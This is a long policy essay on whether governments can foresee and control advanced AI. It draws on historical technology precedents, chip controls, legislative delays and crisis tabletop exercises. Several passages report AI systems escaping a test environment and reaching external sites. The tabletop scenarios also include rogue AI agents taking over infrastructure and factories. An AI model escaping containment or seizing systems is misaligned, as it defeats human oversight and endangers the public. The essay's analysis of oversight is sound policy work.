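In the early 1970s, biologists at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. The scientists themselves warned that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments.

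About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the paused research on recombinant DNA, under precautions that rose with the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter that called for the pause. Congress debated several bills over the next two years and passed none of them.

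As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. The guidelines bound only laboratories that took federal money, though companies mostly followed them too, and the agency relaxed them from the late 1970s as the feared accidents did not happen. The state therefore shaped the technology but barely delayed it. Its task was easy because it could withhold grants from the laboratories and almost nobody yet had a product to sell. That changed in 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms. Private investment soon far exceeded public funding, according to Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford thesis on how states, firms and researchers compete over new technologies.

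### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, the US government did almost all of the country's serious cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. Three researchers at MIT soon produced a working version. British intelligence had found the same methods a few years earlier, but keeping them secret did not prevent others from discovering them.

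The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that encryption would make its targets' messages unreadable. Leung describes several ways it tried to restrict the spread of cryptography. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation that federal law gave the NSA sole control of cryptography research, but backed down when a foundation official challenged the claim. An NSA employee warned the organisers of an engineering conference that papers on encryption might break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications and withdrew both after public protests. A later scheme in which researchers voluntarily submitted papers worked better, and the NSA reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them. But when it asked Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, a reviewer leaked it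 online.

The agency had more success controlling products than research papers. It persuaded IBM to cut by more than half the key length of a cipher that became the national standard, and the government treated strong encryption as a munition that companies needed a licence to export. Demand for encryption from banks and the growing internet gradually weakened these controls. In 1998 a civil liberties group broke the weakened standard with a machine that cost less than $250,000, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions. Officials had acted within a year of the discovery and fought the spread of strong encryption for more than two decades, but they only delayed it.

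The NSA kept pursuing its aims, however. Leung recounts a Reuters report that the agency later paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak random-number generator the default in RSA's products. A state that loses legal control of a technology may still get some of what it wants from a cooperative supplier.

### Civil nuclear power

Governments mostly sided with the builders of nuclear plants and subsidised the reactors that utilities ordered. Residents and campaigners raised the alarm about accidents and waste. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, dates refusals in the United States from 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay, California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany chose to close its reactors in 2011, after Fukushima.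 The list estimates that countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion in value a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives.

Public resistance can keep a technology expensive, and the high cost then gives people another reason to reject it. In the early years of nuclear power, the cost of new capacity fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that from about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn and reactors stayed expensive. It also claims that safety oversight multiplied American construction costs by ten. That is probably too simple, because high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand hurt the industry in the same years.

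These refusals took years to build up and have lasted for decades, but only in some countries. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. In 2025 Italy's cabinet approved a bill to bring nuclear power back. AI Impacts considers public support for current nuclear safety rules a grave mistake. If that is right, voters held back a technology that would have saved lives, so the fact that a refusal succeeded doesn't show that it was wise.

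| | Atomic energy | Recombinant DNA | Public-key cryptography | Civil nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | The US government, with contractors | University biologists | University researchers, then firms | Utilities, with state support |
| What caused alarm | A German bomb, then a Soviet one | Escape of altered bacteria | Loss of foreign intelligence | Accidents and waste |
| What the state did | Built it, monopolised it, offered international control | Attached safety rules to research grants | Pressed researchers, weakened a standard, licensed exports | Tightened rules; in some countries, closed plants |
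| How long that took | Under 8 years from discovery to statute | 23 months from letter to guidelines | Under a year to act, over two decades of dispute | Years to decades |
| Did it hold? | At home until 1954; abroad only until 1949 | Yes, with steadily looser rules | No, though it delayed products | Yes, in some countries |

### Takeovers in war and crisis

Atomic energy is unusual because the state owned the technology from the beginning. More often, the US government has taken over existing companies during an emergency and later handed them back. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920. The Post Office ran the telephone and telegraph companies for a year from August 1918.

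The takeover of radio is the closest of these early cases to AI, because radio was a new technology with obvious military uses. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the navy took over commercial wireless stations and the government ordered amateurs off the air. After the war the navy wanted to keep its monopoly, but Congress refused. In 1919 General Electric instead set up the Radio Corporation of America, with the navy's encouragement, to keep the technology in American hands. This was an early form of soft nationalization, and an admiral attended the company's board meetings.

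During the Second World War, the US government seized dozens of plants and mines, mostly to end labour disputes that threatened production. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, but within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, almost 80% of the insurer AIG and about 60% of General Motors. It had sold its shares in AIG and General Motors by the end of 2013.

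So a government can take over an industry within days if everyone can see the emergency. But the aim was nearly always to keep the industry running, which makes these episodes better precedents for a government that wants superintelligence than for one that wants to prevent it. Most of the assets, such as railways, also stayed where they were, whereas an AI company's researchers can resign or leave the country, and somebody can copy its models.

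### What comparative studies conclude

Leung compared the development of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States in depth. She chose them from seven candidates because they scored highest for economic value, importance to security and breadth of use. She excluded nuclear technology because its uses were too narrow. She used laws, speeches, company statements and earlier histories to follow each technology from basic research to a mature industry, and to examine what states, firms and researchers wanted at each stage and what they could do to get it.

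Three of the patterns Leung identifies hold in all three of her cases. Private money replaces public money as the main source of research funding, the state comes to depend on firms for the best technology, and it tries harder to keep that technology from foreign rivals. In 2019 she predicted that the US government would also try to keep AI from foreign rivals, using tools such as export controls. US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022, match this prediction. Her evidence on public opinion was weaker, since public anger constrained well-known consumer companies in the cryptography disputes but had little effect on aerospace firms.

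The thesis has two limits as a guide to AI. Leung revised her model while studying the cases, so the cases do not test it independently. The pattern also concerns how hard states try rather than how well they succeed. In cryptography, for example, the government's efforts grew for years and then failed.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, looked for technologies that people could have built but didn't. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, explains its examples briefly rather than giving full case studies. Maas has listed about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more work. They include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

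Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than people expected at the time, but that treaties, public pressure or concern about harm drove it in only a few cases. Cost, doubts about whether the technology would work, and infighting explain many of the others. Some of his explanations are doubtful. He says that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because American buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries probably mattered at least as much.

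AI Impacts used a narrower test, looking for cases in which somebody gave up a large gain because it would harm others. It studied nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. When it last updated its list in 2023, it had yet to investigate another eleven cases. It found that social norms backed by enforceable rules can outweigh incentives worth billions of dollars. Regulators also have a personal reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. The group's main doubt about its findings is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives, but a drug company would have captured only a little of that value.

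### Which features predict control

Four features help to explain these outcomes, and frontier AI has a mixed score on them.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Cryptography | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes for training, often no for use |
| Scarce inputs | Yes | No | No | Yes | Chips yes, methods and copied models no |
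| Military use | Very high | Low at first | High | Indirect | High |
| Commercial demand | None at first | Low until about 1980 | Grew fast in the 1980s | High, with substitutes | Very high |

Inspectors can monitor a technology more easily when it needs large, visible facilities. Nuclear reactors are hard to hide, and training a frontier AI model currently takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Officials can find these buildings, but they would have more trouble finding out what happens inside, because a data centre that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine. Models are also harder to monitor once they have been trained, because they can run on a handful of chips.

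Scarce inputs give a government something to withhold. AI depends on scarce inputs too, because a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, using machines and memory that few suppliers can provide. The knowledge is much less scarce. The files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Barnett also cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

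How long chip controls would work depends heavily on where in that range the true rate falls. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and a group could hide 100, the group would need methods a thousand times as efficient to train the same model in the same time. Reaching that efficiency would take a little over six years at 3 times a year, and about twenty months at 60 times a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has a reason to stress that time is short. But his evidence about chips also counts against the claim that governments are already too late.

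When a technology has military uses, states want to control it and are unwilling to stop developing it. This explains the secrecy around atomic weapons, the NSA's persistence, and why neither superpower would give up the bomb first. It also makes state involvement in AI much more likely than a halt to its development.

Of the four, commercial demand is the least favorable to restraint. Recombinant DNA was easy to pause before it had products, and cryptography became hard to contain once banks needed it. Countries that refused nuclear power could still burn coal and gas. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, might never be completed, and offered no profits along the way. AI models already earn money at every stage. Frontier AI therefore resembles atomic energy in its equipment but is closer to cryptography in its methods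 and market.

### How far the choice of cases weakens the lesson

This evidence comes from cases that researchers picked, often because they already knew the outcome. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects, by definition, only technologies that people resisted, so it cannot show how often resistance succeeds. The rate of restraint would be 50% if Maas's 160 candidates came from 320 equally tempting technologies, but 1% if they came from 16,000. Nobody has counted the total.

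The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Maas points out that people remember the weapons states built and forget those that were planned but never built. Leung considered only technologies that had developed all the way from research to mature industry, which excludes any that a government stopped early. The four cases above include both successes and failures, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, let alone others such as the strength of a rival.

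The objection weakens any estimate of how likely restraint is for AI more than it weakens the claim that restraint is possible, since a few genuine examples are enough to disprove that it never happens. They refute Vinge only if the temptation was as strong as the one he had in mind, which is doubtful for vaccine trials but not for nuclear weapons.

The record of nuclear weapons programmes is also close to complete. According to Verfassungsblog, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 of them. Ten states are generally believed to have built a bomb, so roughly seven in ten stopped short, although the weapon promised security and prestige. Many of those that stopped were protected by a nuclear-armed ally or gave way to pressure from one, and no such protection existed when the first bomb was being built. The world has so far survived ten states building the bomb, whereas AI Impacts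 warns that a single powerful AI system might put everyone at risk.

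## Whether governments notice in time

A government depends on company disclosures, testing institutes, intelligence services, and incidents that become public to learn what the models inside a data centre can do. These sources differ in how early they give warning and how far officials can trust them.

### How a state finds out

A developer's staff are the first to learn what a new model can do, because they use it for weeks or months before anyone else sees it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that knowing what companies are building may prove critical, since they may reach human-level AI before governments do. It quoted Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, who asked what the US government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. Since January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to report critical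 safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Disclosure to the federal government is still mostly voluntary, and a company may play down a danger that would delay a launch or exaggerate an ability that would attract investors.

Public testing institutes exist to check such claims. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and the United States soon followed, but their staff mostly need a company's consent to examine a model before release. In early August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models. Six weeks later its parameters were still unclear, according to the AFP report *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (eNCA, 2026). Even with full access, testers would find it much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can.

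Intelligence services are most useful for watching other countries. American law limits what the CIA and the NSA may collect on companies at home, so these agencies may know more about a Chinese laboratory's chip purchases than about a new model in San Francisco. Intelligence services can also miss the event they are looking for. On 20 September 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier, and American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from it. The debris confirmed the test, and President Truman announced it within days of the estimate. A model that becomes dangerous releases no comparable physical evidence from its data centre.

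That leaves incidents, which are hard to ignore but tend to come late.

### What people expected in 2013 and 2014

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI "just fine" and answered "probably not". In *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he collected other people's opinions, which he said were not a representative sample. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected steady progress followed by a last-minute scramble to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. Jonah Sinick, a former charity researcher, was more hopeful, pointing out that only two nuclear weapons had been used in war. He also thought that powerful people tended to be rational and would have increasingly good information.

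Paul Christiano, who later led AI safety work at the US government's testing institute, gave the most detailed grounds for optimism. He thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that machines able to compete with humans in all areas were coming, and that governments would grow more concerned as this became clearer. He also expected each problem of controlling AI to be only slightly harder than the one before, so people would have practised on easier cases. If one model were far more capable than its predecessor, however, that practice might not carry over.

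A year later, Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky made opposing predictions that we can now check. *Will AGI surprise the world?* (Muehlhauser, 2014) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the public would see each breakthrough as one more press release, like the news that a computer had won a television quiz. The same few people would worry, and everyone else would use the news to support what they already believed. Muehlhauser expected policymakers to start responding once prestigious scientists said that AI was plausibly two to six decades away, much as they had responded to ozone depletion and global warming. But he thought they would then fail to fund the necessary work or to coordinate. One commenter thought people would be frightened by machines that move, but not by a smarter "talking box".

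Muehlhauser was closer to being right. Several eminent AI researchers warned in 2023 that the technology could cause human extinction, and by the end of that year Britain had hosted an international summit and opened its institute. Yudkowsky underestimated how many people would notice, though he was right that many would interpret the news through their existing politics. The reader was wrong, because software caused the alarm of 2026.

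Bostrom also wrote that if prestigious scientists came to think superintelligence might be imminent, the major intelligence agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it (quoted in Carrigan 2023, *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*). Tracking only the leading project would be easier than tracking everyone, because agencies could concentrate on the few best-funded groups. The nationalisation he predicted could then follow promptly.

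Carrigan's title is so far a fair description of the last step, since many prominent scientists have given such warnings and no state has taken over a frontier developer. Bostrom's passage is even weaker on who has to be convinced. Bostrom moves quickly from scientists to spies to political leaders, but in 2026 the leaders were the ones who disagreed.

### The alarm of 2026

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Anthropic reported a similar scare. This was close to the kind of warning event that writers on AI had long imagined, since software had reached external systems that its makers had not meant it to reach but had done limited harm.

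Congress became alarmed only in September, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on the 8th that he had left the industry. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his shares in Anthropic to say so, and that several current employees publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, called for urgent action. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours.

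The order of events suggests that politicians respond differently to technical disclosures than to personal testimony. Legislators can judge a man who gives up a fortune to warn them, or a chief executive who asks his own industry to slow down, but few can judge how serious it is that a model escaped from a test.

Even so, they disagreed about what they had been told. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fears were overstated. He said companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to take the lead. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing. The senior Democrat on one committee told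 Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

The calendar and the committee system also made it harder for Congress to act. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the November elections. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several committees can claim jurisdiction over it, and eNCA notes that they rarely act together. Some members wanted a select committee, but others privately objected that it would intrude on existing ones. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's announcement.

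Any legislature would find it hard to act in the few days before an election, and caution may have been the better policy. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill to require an off switch for powerful models, argued for deliberate and prudent lawmaking. But acting did not get much easier afterwards. The White House obtained its voluntary accord with six companies at the end of September, and the Sanders–Casar bills were still in committee in late November.

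Anton Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that once human-level AI is in wide use, governments will receive wake-up calls about all kinds of issues all day and will struggle to pick out the ones that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that officials receive 1,000 reports of dangerous AI behaviour and ten are real signs of a loss of control. A good test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 reports. Only nine of the 59 flagged reports, or 15%, are then real. An official who waits for better evidence would usually be right but disastrously wrong in a few cases.

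### Officials rehearse a crisis

Researchers have tried to learn how officials would behave by having them act out a crisis. RAND's "Day After" exercises last two hours and need no preparation. Typically, ten to sixteen people play the senior members of the US National Security Council, who must advise the president on a crisis that changes halfway through. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its total in the hundreds.

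*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, water and power across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and started to take over factories.

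The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to counter Chinese action near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first days could rule out the right response. The players found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

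They also doubted that the government had the people to work out what had happened, because most AI experts work for private companies. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in a single run. The researchers also chose to emphasise loss of control. The exercises are therefore better evidence of what officials would need to know than of how likely such an attack is.

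In another scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within twelve months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of this scenario. Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in ten later exercises on an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, put early-warning systems at the top of their list of needs.

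European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players lost time arguing about whether this was a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. They could not test the model themselves and had to rely on its developer's account of the risk. The government had also publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. A government in that position may be slow to acknowledge a problem even after noticing it.

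The Intelligence Rising games simulate years rather than a week. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team invests in AI research and takes up to two policy actions, which it can keep secret. Governments were mostly slow and reactive. When they acted firmly early on, they sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns. AI decided an American presidential election in only a few games, near the end.

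This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 43 games. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted early, so the lag is partly their own assumption. The same three people designed, refereed and reported on the games, and they had written records for only 17 of them. Most players were students, researchers or people who worked on AI, not officials. The finding that attention drifted away is more informative, because no rule required it.

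Players in all these exercises also knew they had come to discuss an AI crisis, whereas real officials would first have to recognise one amid their other work. The exercises therefore probably overstate how readily governments would notice a crisis. They may also understate how well governments would then respond, because a real cabinet has more than two hours and a much larger staff.

### Sixty-four months

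Even a government that notices at once needs time to make a law. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use, such as marking exams or scoring loan applicants, and had no real rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, 64 months after its proposal.

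The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act helps officials notice risks as well, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ training operations, and the makers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents.

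AI changed a great deal in the meantime. When the Commission made its proposal, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later estimated that GPT-3 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about nine seconds. By November 2026, according to press reports on METR's update that month, the length had reached about a working week, or 40 hours. That is roughly a 16,000-fold increase in 67 months, or one doubling every 4.8 months.

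Both the starting and ending figures are uncertain. The nine seconds are based on a small number of very short tasks, and the doubts that METR and Naam have raised about recent measurements apply to the working week. The tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model counts as able to do them even if it succeeds only half the time. But if the growth were ten times smaller, it would still be a factor of 1,600, or more than ten doublings. Models that can do longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, so the growth shows how quickly the subject of a law can change but gives little indication of how concerned lawmakers should be.

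Some public bodies have acted much faster. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, in March 2019. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April. The table compares these delays with growth in task length at two rates. METR found that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and the recent press figure is 3.6 months.

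| Action | Delay | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | 3 days | 1% | 2% |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 10 days | 3% | 7% |
| American guidelines on recombinant DNA | 23 months | 10 times | 84 times |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement | 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 64 months | 570 times | 225,000 times |

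A trend as steep as the one behind the bottom right-hand figure is unlikely to last five years, so that figure is not a forecast. Executive action takes days, which is fast enough for almost any plausible rate of progress, but ordinary legislation takes years, which is too slow for the rates of the last few years unless the law is general enough to cover models that nobody has built yet.

But acting quickly depends on certain conditions. The Italian authority and the aviation regulator already had the legal power to act, knew what to switch off, and used a remedy they could reverse. The players in the Robot Insurgency scenario could meet within hours of the attack and still not know whether to call Beijing for help or prepare for war with it.

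### Early ignorance and late control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. The European Commission failed to foresee how AI would develop when it drafted a law in 2021 that left out general-purpose models, which soon mattered most. A government that waited for certainty about these models would find it slow and expensive to change how they are used.

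Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. A duty to report incidents fits that advice, because it imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small and provides evidence if it doesn't. Leicht goes further and argues that most detailed policy for superintelligence written now will miss the point. He would rather protect governments' ability to understand AI and make sound decisions, and leave the specific rules until human-level systems are in wide use. RAND's players, who wanted detailed response plans before a crisis, seem to disagree. But much of what they asked for, such as technical staff and secure communications, would be useful under almost any later policy.

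Leicht's advice assumes that some years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and he says it does not hold for a rapid intelligence explosion. Bostrom divides this transition, called a takeoff, into three kinds: slow (decades or longer), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). In his review of *Superintelligence*, Miles Brundage reports that Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff but wants people to take a moderate or fast one quite seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) expects a gradual takeoff, in which many parts of society adjust together as AI improves, but does not rule out a sudden one.

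Most technologies have improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looked for cases in which a single advance brought more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate. It verified only about five, and found the arguments that AI would be an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. But even gradual progress can be too fast for legislatures. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and its enforcement, without any sudden jump.

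In a gradual takeoff, officials would see several warning events and could learn from their mistakes in handling the early ones. In a takeoff lasting days, they could use only the powers, staff and plans they already had. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises thought the United States had not yet done the thinking needed for such a plan.

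## What governments stand to gain or lose, and who influences them

A government that sees superintelligence coming will act only if it also wants to. Officials have reasons to take control of AI and reasons to leave its developers alone, and the same fact often supports both. For example, a security agency that wants to keep a powerful model from everyone else will also want the company to deliver the next version as soon as possible.

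### Reasons to take control

In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. A company could break that monopoly without guns if its machines could shut down power stations or military networks. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Amodei sells the technology, and his forecast may be wrong, but a government that thought it even slightly likely to be right would want a say in who runs such a system.

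Security gives officials a reason to act even when they trust the developer, because foreign spies could steal a model and terrorists could use one to design a weapon. Protecting tax revenue is a less obvious motive. The US government collects about 85% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, much of it from wages. If machines did most paid work, Congress would have to tax profits or computing power instead, and companies can shift profits abroad more easily than workers can relocate.

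Governments also need legitimacy, meaning that people accept their right to rule. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He points out that the companies themselves have told the government about the danger. After a disaster, officials could hardly claim that they had not been warned.

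### Reasons to leave developers alone

Washington's strongest motive for limiting AI regulation is economic. According to CityNews, President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. A fall in AI shares would reduce both retirement savings and tax receipts, and if it followed a new rule, voters would probably blame whoever imposed it.

Armed forces also have reason not to antagonise developers, because the state comes to depend on private firms for the best technology, as Leung found in earlier industries. A ministry with only three or four suppliers can't easily punish one of them. The fear of falling behind is another reason. "The risk of not being first is high," Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October.

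Officials who worry about China may leave American companies alone, or they may decide, as Aschenbrenner expected, that the work is too important for companies to do by themselves. The timing of benefits and harms probably matters more. Higher share prices and new weapons arrive before the next election, while the worst harms are uncertain and may come under another president. Even a government that cared equally about security and growth would therefore tend to wait to act.

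### Why five companies can defeat 340 million people

Companies also have an advantage in influencing the decision. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share, because each member benefits even without helping. Small groups with a lot at stake do much better.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and bring each of 340 million Americans a benefit worth $100. The companies would lose $10 billion and the public would gain $34 billion, so the country would be $24 billion better off. Now suppose $20 million of lobbying lowers the chance that the rule passes by five percentage points. A single company that spends the money saves $100 million on average, so it will lobby even if the other four contribute nothing.

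If a citizen gives $20 to the other side and her money is just as effective per dollar, she raises the chance of passage by one in 20 million. On average, that is worth $1,700 to the whole country, but only about a two-thousandth of a cent to her. Giving the $20 would be generous, but neither she nor anyone else has a selfish reason to do it.

Even when their lives are at stake, people have little reason to organise, because each of them has only a tiny effect on the outcome. Suppose the rule cut everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $13 million, so the rule would be worth $13,000 to each person, or 130 times as much as before. Her $20 would still bring her less than a tenth of a cent.

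Olson's argument assumes that people act mostly out of self-interest, and many don't. It also works less well once an issue becomes prominent. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed in 1980 that rules that burden a few people and benefit many do sometimes pass, usually after a scandal, when an ambitious politician or campaigner takes up the cause. The alarm of September 2026 gave politicians a similar opportunity. Elections also let the larger group act without first raising money, because voting takes no more effort when AI is one of the reasons for a vote.

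### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or agencies come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result, because industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative website, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never let a new airline into the main American routes in forty years.

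Regulatory capture can make rules weaker or stricter. Companies may persuade officials to drop a costly requirement, or they may ask for one that costs their competitors more. Campaigners with sincere motives may want the same rules as an industry. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays from conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they made money on those days. So even if AI safety campaigners are sincere, the companies that agree with them may not be.

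It's hard to distinguish a government captured by an industry from one that wants growth, because both will often do what the industry asks. Cases in which the two would act differently are useful for telling them apart.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Capture that weakens rules | Officials soften a measure after affected companies lobby them, even at some cost to security or revenue. |
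| Capture that excludes competitors | Leading companies ask for rules that burden newcomers more than themselves, and officials agree. |
| State interest | Officials pursue security, revenue or growth, and overrule companies that get in the way. |
| An official's private interest | The decision helps the official or a friend, with little clear benefit to the state or the industry. |

### The calls to slow down

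Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives critics ample material to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, a charge he acknowledges the company has faced before. He proposed three steps. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

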